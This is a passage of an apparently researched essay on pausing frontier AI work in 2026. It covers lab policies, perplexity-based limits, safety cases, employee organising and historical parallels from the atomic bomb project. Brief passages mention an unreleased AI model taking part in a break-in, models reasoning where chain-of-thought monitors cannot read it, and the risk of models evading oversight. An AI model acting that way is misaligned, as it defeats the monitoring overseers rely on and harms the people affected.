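At Anthropic, the directors can overrule Amodei. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, lists escalation to both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases. Escalation does not give the trust authority to stop the work itself, and it can still act only through the directors it elects.

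### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic once had a firmer commitment to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Such conditions were normal in early policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development if a company could not manage the risks.

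Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

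That argument has some merit, because a pause prevents less harm when rivals continue. But it justifies a higher threshold for pausing alone, not an exemption for any company in a close race. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new promise no longer applies. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant.

In the nine months after Transformer, a publication on AI policy, ran an article on the change titled *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work without any law requiring it. Anthropic's new policy probably did not require its November delay, because the leading American companies are so close to one another. Under the 2023 policy, employees or directors could have accused the company of breaking its word if it trained a model without adequate safeguards, but that accusation is harder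 to make under the new policy.

Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The author calls it a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. He grants that the November delay no longer depends on rivals, but objects that Anthropic can still end the delay at any time.

### A 14-day wait before AI improves AI

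Both companies have proposed rules for later halts. Amodei proposed that Anthropic wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. It would give researchers some time to find dangerous behaviour before a new model influences its successor.

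The wait will probably do Anthropic little harm, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and will lack the new one's advantages for only two weeks. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

A 60-day wait would matter much more. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22 and its next two models 48 days later. If Opus 5.5 had counted as advancing the frontier and the wait had started on its release, Anthropic could not have used it for capabilities research until after those newer models were out. At that pace, Anthropic could make little use of each model in building the next.

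Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule. An embedded evaluator could check what Anthropic counts as safety research by looking at how researchers used a new model and asking what their projects were for. A project's purpose would often be hard to classify, because a better method for training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Outsiders without an evaluator's access cannot check, and no law requires the 14-day wait.

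### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all frontier developers agree not to cross a shared limit until they reach a specific safety milestone. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To make the case, he had to publish OpenAI's measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

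Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a passage of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second one, and so on. The log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, about the same as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. At 45% it would score 0.8. OpenAI's scores have since fallen below 0.8 as models gained skill in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, which correspond to a probability of about 50% for each correct token.

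The main attraction of his proposal is that it doesn't depend on knowing what the new abilities will be. Evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, but a perplexity limit would stop developers before their models gained unfamiliar abilities. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He expects those monitors to become less reliable as models improve.

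Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −800 for each. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.8, while the other divides it into 1,200 and scores 0.67. Only the second would cross a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of their models had seen in training.

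According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparison. Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Because some text is inherently unpredictable, scores will approach an unknown floor, and small improvements near it may bring large gains in ability. The fourth weakness is probably the most damaging for a limit. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity at all, so a company could obey the limit and still make rapid progress through later training.

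A developer could also cheat a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They support a perplexity limit as part of a wider agreement, but think other ways of pacing AI would work better.

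Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, and a week later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. Neither Altman nor Pachocki committed OpenAI to a specific number. Pachocki did not say who would verify compliance, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. An evaluator inside each company could run every new model on the same secret text, but would also need to know about every model the company had trained.

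Altman connected the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six technology companies agreed on September 29 to develop safety standards. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable. A company that broke a limit agreed under the accord would risk its reputation but would face no legal penalty.

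### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has also begun using safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them. For a training run, the argument might be that the model can't reach the internet, that monitoring would detect an attempt, and that staff could shut the model down in time. Evidence against any of these claims would be a reason not to continue.

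Safety cases are more flexible than a perplexity limit because they can cover dangers at any stage of training. But Larsen and his co-authors consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit, which at least involves a number. The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and a skilful writer can make weak evidence look strong.

In the nuclear industry, a regulator can reject an operator's safety case. At OpenAI, managers and the Safety Advisory Group judge the company's safety case, possibly with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. Outside groups such as METR or Redwood could check the evidence if OpenAI gave them access, but they could not stop the run.

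### Whether any law can compel a halt

Current AI laws apply mainly to finished models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Its risk assessments apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Most of the training that OpenAI paused in 2026 would fall outside the framework. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so the company can change them without breaking the law.

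The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and the US government has used export controls to restrict finished models. Neither power is designed to stop a training run in California. The law Amodei proposes would let the US government stop one. He wants the law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

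## Resignations, unions and strike proposals at AI companies

Managers decided on every halt at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and some researchers there wanted them to go further. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could still learn to control these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Staff also debated whether the companies should keep training frontier models but use them only internally.

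The middle course has a weakness, because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some outside the two companies, and didn't say how many people were on each side. Even if all the sources were employees, they would be about 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The report is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but it doesn't show whether 50 people or 5,000 want training to stop.

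Managers can ignore a petition for a halt, but employees who want one can still resign, talk to outsiders, refuse particular work or strike. None of these gives them authority over a training run, but each can make it harder to continue.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision and that his warnings drew lawmakers' attention.

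The endorsements made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. But his colleagues did not threaten to resign too, so Anthropic was embarrassed but did not face a shortage of staff. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days, but he had already signed the July letter, and there is no public evidence that the resignation changed his plans.

Employees can threaten to resign to win concessions, but they lose that leverage once they leave. They can then only speak out, and sometimes their contracts forbid even that. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, revealed that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that after staff protested, Google told them it would not enforce the clause against former employees and removed it from new contracts. Employees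 wanted Google to remove it from existing contracts too, because an internal assurance is weaker than a change in the contract.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined it.

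Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she still had access because she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards, but this does not establish whether she used it.

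OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made in a joint letter, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Neither side published evidence that would settle the dispute.

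If the former employees are right, a researcher can lose their job for talking to evaluators the company invited in. That would be a serious problem for embedded evaluators, who need staff to tell them where to look. If OpenAI is right, staff can object safely as long as they follow every rule on confidential information. Objecting within those rules is harder for safety researchers than for most employees, because much of their evidence of danger is confidential.

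Colleagues can't tell which account is true, so a cautious person might keep quiet either way. Wang and the others said the dismissals were already having this effect. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators.

### The DeepMind union drive

Staff at Google DeepMind in London tried to gain a formal role in decisions. In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind who took part in a vote supported seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with their union. DeepMind's general staff had not voted, as Nolan noted, although headlines such as Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* made it sound like a vote of the whole office. The unions hoped to represent about 1,000 people, so if 100 members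 had taken part, the 98 yes votes would have come from about a tenth of that group.

A ballot of all staff can have a very different result from a vote of union members. At Rockstar Games in Britain, 75.3% of voters rejected union recognition in November on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

The DeepMind organisers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and to set up an independent ethics body. They also asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers and for each employee's right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

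If one engineer used this individual right to refuse work on a targeting system, Google could give the task to another. The project would stop only if many people refused, or if the few who did had skills that Google could not find elsewhere. The right would mainly let employees follow their consciences, although refusals would also show managers how unpopular a project was.

On May 20, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend. If talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

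To show the committee that most workers were in favour, CWU and its partner Unite also collected signatures across Google UK. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that Google will not learn who signed, which makes signing early much less risky. Unlike the letters to Pichai, the petition goes to the committee, which can overrule Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google also let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new law on workplace access.

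By December 1, DeepMind's staff were preparing to vote on union representation. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent all 1,200 of them if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hoped that more than half the staff would vote. If 601 people did, 301 yes votes, from about a quarter of the staff, could win recognition for everyone.

Winning recognition might not give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. The unions had formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, which are generally understood not to include corporate strategy, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Google also argues that strategy falls outside such bargaining. It could agree to discuss the contracts, but recognition alone would not force it to.

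Union organisers at Google have considered a "research strike", in which staff would stop work likely to improve Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. This could slow Google's next model while other services kept running, and is the closest employees could come to imposing a pause themselves. British law protects strikers only if a union has balloted them and the dispute is mainly about employment matters. A strike against a military contract might not meet the second condition, so the organisers would probably need to link it to an employment issue such as the right to refuse work.

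Striking would also take more courage than signing a petition. In 2024, Google fired 28 employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Liguori, who had helped organise the union, later decided that petitions weren't enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, as quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

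### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that researchers worried about safety should consider organising instead of quitting. He thinks companies can't easily replace them, that US law protects employees who act together, and that employees of rival companies could make agreements that would get the companies into antitrust trouble if they made them themselves. He doesn't expect official unions, which need majority support in a secret ballot, but a group of two could be enough to start.

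#### Can companies replace them?

Alexander expects a company to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out. Curi's reporting partly supports this. The best researchers are scarce, and a few have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to support state regulation. These concessions are much smaller than abandoning a training run would be, so they don't show that researchers could win a halt.

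The October dismissals show that OpenAI is willing to lose individual safety researchers. Alexander's argument is about dozens of people leaving together, so the dismissals don't refute it. But a safety group might not include the people a training run depends on, in which case the company could carry on without the group for some time.

Pay in shares also complicates strikes. Rich researchers can afford to strike, while newer colleagues could lose shares they have not yet fully earned if the company fires them. A halt could also reduce the value of everyone's shares. OpenAI's staff had a share sale to protect when they backed Altman in 2023, but employees striking for a pause would act against their financial interests. Steinhorn cites stock options as one reason tech unions have been rare. In the US, 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10%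 in other industries.

The researchers' bargaining power may not last, because AI systems are beginning to do their work. Alexander warns that this could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. During a strike, managers could leave AI agents running experiments, and a strike would stop less research as those agents became able to do more of it unaided. A strike might even encourage a company to automate sooner. Liguori argues that, for now, systems such as Gemini and Claude need people to maintain them continuously. She is probably right, but a company might need far fewer people to maintain an existing model than to build the next one.

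#### What does the law protect?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union men who had walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. Alexander is therefore right that a small, informal group can have legal protection.

The group's demands must be connected to its members' interests as employees. Whistleblower protection or safety team staffing would probably qualify, and the replacement of researchers by AI might too. Alexander concedes that the danger of AI destroying the world probably would not qualify. As he understands the law, a general disaster counts only if it would harm working conditions more than it would harm everything else.

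The law has other gaps that matter here:

- It does not cover supervisors, or managers who shape company policy. A chief scientist or the head of a large team could be the hardest person to replace and have no right to strike under the act.
- It generally does not protect employees who refuse part of their work while drawing pay for the rest. A DeepMind-style research strike could therefore cost American researchers their jobs, even if their demand concerned working conditions.
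- A company can permanently replace people who strike for better conditions. It must normally offer them suitable jobs that open up later, but the wait could be long.

Researchers on work visas take a further risk if they strike. A worker on an H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, does not lose their immigration status merely by striking. But if the company fires them, they usually have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A sought-after researcher might easily find a new sponsor, though perhaps only at a rival building the same kind of model. Even if the dismissal was unlawful, the worker could have to leave the United States long before a labour case ended.

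Alexander's reply to most of these problems is that companies would not dare to fire dozens of scarce researchers, whatever the law allowed. His argument then depends less on the legal premise and more on the researchers being hard to replace. The law may give too little protection to those who are easy to replace, who need it most.

#### Could rival employees agree to strike?

Alexander suggests that employee groups at competing companies could coordinate their refusals. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order researchers to build a looped transformer, a model that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning where monitors can't read it. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's employee group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic built one. If it would, both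 groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead.

This works like the conditional pledges that can rescue a stalled petition, but it demands more because each side promises to stop work instead of adding a name. OpenAI's staff would have to believe that Anthropic's staff would strike months later, when Anthropic might be offering them large bonuses not to.

American antitrust law treats unions more leniently than companies. Employees who act on their own and in their own interests are largely exempt, but they can lose the exemption if they join forces with employers. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union in New York that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out competing equipment. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their employees to agree on a halt that the companies could not lawfully arrange themselves,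 a court might see a similar scheme. Alexander admits that his example may be on the edge of legality, depending partly on how much it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal" between the two men.

A demand about model design is also less like an ordinary labour dispute than a demand about pay, which weakens the claim to an exemption even if no executive is involved. Alexander would still welcome borderline cases, because he thinks human-level AI could arrive before a lawsuit ends and that any penalties would be weak. That may be a reasonable bet for an organiser, but it would do little to reassure an employee named in the lawsuit.

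The groups would also have to share information. Employees may be better monitors than outside inspectors because they are well placed to notice if their own company breaks an agreement. But to warn their counterparts, OpenAI's researchers might have to reveal an unreleased design to people at a competitor. OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and it could dismiss these researchers with a stronger case. The groups could reduce this risk by reporting to a trusted outsider, who would tell each side only whether the other had kept its promise.

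Even a successful agreement would leave Meta, DeepSeek and others free to build the same model. Alexander hopes it would give the industry a standard to adopt or a government a basis for a treaty. An employee group could start with easier demands, such as a deadline for the company to admit embedded evaluators. That would hold the company to a promise it had already made, and it would not require help from a rival's staff.

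### A veto over military use

Strikes and resignations put pressure on the people making a decision. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) instead proposes giving a committee the authority to block the military use of AI research. The proposal is mainly meant for universities. The committee could, for example, stop a university from transferring a system to a weapons maker, but researchers could still study the technology and publish their findings.

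Their sample committee has three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any faculty member or outside community representative could bring a case. The committee would have 30 days to decide, and five of its eight members would have to support a veto. It could act only on risks defined in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would review each veto every year.

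Sahoo and colleagues compare this to the boards that review medical experiments on people. American researchers can't begin most federally funded studies of this kind without a board's approval, and a university that ignored the rules could lose its funding. The comparison supports the idea that a committee can have real authority over research, but these boards look mainly at risks to participants and have no control over what others later do with the results.

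One objection is that governments or other powerful groups could capture such a committee and use it to suppress research they disliked. Sahoo and colleagues accept this danger but think it is better than having no constraint on military use. They would limit the danger with narrow rules, public decisions and appeals. These safeguards are more convincing than the claim that the only alternative is to do nothing, since there are already constraints such as export controls, which they discuss elsewhere in the paper.

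Sahoo and colleagues respond to the objection that vetoes would slow research. They say that a review would take 30 to 60 days and affect only work with clear military risks, and that some loss of speed is worth accepting. Critics may also ask who gave the committee its authority. Sahoo and colleagues suggest elections or transparent appointments, fixed terms and public meetings, and they want the communities most exposed to military AI to lead.

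Their sample rules don't achieve that last aim. Blocking a project takes five of the eight votes, so the two community representatives can't block anything without three other members. If wrongly allowing a weapon is much worse than wrongly blocking a useful product, as the proposal implies, the threshold should probably be lower than five. The paper also says the proposal would leave publication alone, but one of its model grant conditions would require the committee to review research before publication.

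A company could set up a similar committee, and the independent ethics body that DeepMind's staff want might become one if Google gave it binding powers. Such a committee would have to act before the company signed a contract. A committee created at Google now could block a new contract or a renewal of the Pentagon agreement, but not a particular lawful use under the existing agreement.

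## Atomic scientists: the publication silence and the 1945 petition

Physicists twice tried to limit the danger of the atomic bomb by acting together. In 1939 a few of them asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results on nuclear chain reactions. In July 1945, scientists who had helped build the bomb petitioned President Truman over how to use it. The work continued both times, so neither was a research pause, but the organisers ran into problems that anyone organising a pause may face. In 1939 one important laboratory would not join, and in 1945 the petition never reached Truman.

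### A request for silence, 1939

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and those split other atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had the idea in 1933 and feared from the start that it could lead to a bomb. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

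In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms could split, which made a chain reaction much more plausible. Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

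On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later known as Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris might soon run the same experiments. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to restrict publication and that he would cable if they took definite steps. The letters and cables of Joliot and Szilard show that Szilard did not yet ask him to withhold anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy.

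By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then urged Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority. He was outnumbered two to one, so he asked the journal to delay printing.

They soon learned that Joliot's group, which had received no cable, had published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split atom, which helps determine whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

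On March 31, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately, so research could continue with very little disruption. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

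### Why Joliot's group published

Joliot and his colleagues replied on April 5 that the plan was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news organisation, had publicised the Washington group's neutron work in February. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect and asked whether Joliot would still delay his papers. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing. In a letter later that month he accepted an agreement in principle, but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to work on the subject.

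*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official US account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. The April cable is better evidence of what Joliot said at the time, though he had other reasons. Members of the group later said, in recollections Weart collected, that they had doubted everyone would keep such an unusual pact. They thought that if others published first, the group might have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before a bomb. They also thought that privately circulated papers would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

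It also mattered who made the request. As far as the French knew, its only backers were two Central European refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. The French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. Szilard had gained Bohr's cooperation and a temporary concession from Fermi, but he had not made this support clear to the French, the group he most needed to persuade.

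Joliot was right that the plan needed every capable laboratory, and his own refusal was enough to end it, which makes the episode an example of the unilateralist's curse. His judgement was defensible given what physicists then knew. They imagined a bomb containing tons of natural uranium, which would have been impractical. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating enough of the rare form of uranium, uranium-235.

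In April, the *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers and the French group published its estimate of the number of neutrons per split atom. Physicists kept publishing freely for about another year, although some withheld individual papers.

### Control through the journals, 1940

In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published. The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, set one up that spring with a subcommittee on uranium. When editors were unsure about a paper, they sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to the other members and then told the editor whether to print it. Smyth reports that the system was very successful, although it was entirely voluntary.

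Szilard's plan had depended on every laboratory that could do the work choosing not to publish, so each additional laboratory made it more likely that one would. A laboratory that did not trust the others to stay silent also had a reason to publish first.

Breit's committee instead needed a few editors to cooperate. If an author who thought secrecy was pointless submitted a paper, the committee could still stop its publication. Authors also had less reason to fear that a less secretive rival would publish first, because the committee could hold back the rival's paper too.

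This worked only because physicists had few other ways to publish technical results. Journal editors could not have stopped someone from giving a newspaper interview or carrying a manuscript abroad, and the committee did not control foreign journals. The new system also had gaps at first. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of element 93, an important step towards plutonium.

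The committee's task was easier than Szilard's had been, because war had broken out in September 1939 and more scientists now saw a reason for secrecy. Joliot's group stopped publishing at about that time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *World War II*. Most American physicists later joined war work, so they had fewer papers to submit. The journals were a good place to control publication, but these other changes also contributed to the silence.

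American physicists withheld two especially useful results in 1940: that a reactor could produce plutonium, and that carbon could slow neutrons enough to make a reactor work. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured carbon in January 1941 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his graphite was impure. He could not check his result against Fermi's unpublished one. German scientists then concentrated on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy was probably not the only reason for this choice, since another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised the problem of impurities.

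A complete halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

### The petition of July 1945

Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared a German bomb. By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and the American bomb was almost ready. In June, a Chicago committee led by James Franck recommended demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On June 21 the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and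 without warning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Szilard had tried to reach Truman in the spring through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass on his memorandum. He then wrote a petition. In the July 3 draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked that the United States not use them "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people signed it at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's Chicago site, though Szilard later remembered about 53. Instead of submitting this version, he rewrote it to gain more support.

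The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman to rule that the country "shall not resort to the use of atomic bombs in this war" unless the United States had published "in detail" the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan, "knowing these terms", had refused to surrender. Even then, the signers wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They did not ask him to stop research or bomb production, or ask for a demonstration.

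Szilard and 69 others signed the petition. They included the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, junior chemists and a technician. Counts vary because the signatures were spread over nine copies. Szilard reported 67, but *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) reports 70 names on the composite list in the National Archives.

Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, wrote petitions of their own:

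- Eighteen supported Szilard's draft but replaced its last paragraph. They wanted the United States to warn Japan that it would use a new weapon if Japan refused to surrender.
- At least 67 asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted their signatures in the archive and found his own among them.
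- George Parker and D. S. Ballantine wrote a "counterpetition" in favour of using the bomb. They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to share the feelings of people with children fighting in the Pacific.

Szilard's Chicago petition and the first two Oak Ridge petitions had 155 signatures in total, which is probably why one book says 155 people signed Szilard's petition alone. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, nobody circulated Szilard's petition because Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to.

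### How the petition missed Truman

Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and on July 19 he gave the petition to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory. The signed copy was in an envelope intended only for someone authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, on July 25. Groves kept it for about a week.

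The petition reached the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, on August 1. An assistant put it in a secret file, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. In *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* (1963), Knebel and Bailey reported from the project's files that Nichols had recommended sending the papers to Truman "with proper comments".

Groves was hardly a neutral messenger. On July 4, while Szilard was circulating the draft, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking material to use against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

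A War Department memorandum from 1946 gave three reasons for not forwarding the petition: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the four-member panel, and Truman was abroad. The first reason was largely true. The second was only partly fair, because the panel reported that scientists disagreed but itself recommended military use. The third was weak, since officials in Washington were sending messages about the bomb to Truman's delegation at the Potsdam Conference in Germany.

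The petition might have changed little even if Truman had read it. On July 26 the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. The government could have argued that both of Szilard's conditions had been met, though his supporters could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough because they did not say whether Japan could keep its emperor.

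Kirstein argues that officials and historians have exaggerated the signers' opposition to the bomb. He is right about the final text, which the 1946 memorandum overstated by describing it as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war". He is less convincing about the July 3 draft, which mentions conditions in the body but none in its closing request.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to poll its scientists. Daniels (1945) explains in his memorandum, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, that section chiefs showed the questions to staff individually and each voter put the number of their chosen option in an envelope. He dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. Ptak (2008) places the poll before the first bomb test on July 16, so it probably took place on Thursday, July 12.

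| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most likely to make Japan surrender quickly, at the lowest human cost to US forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
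| 4. Give a public experimental demonstration, but make no military use of the weapon | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

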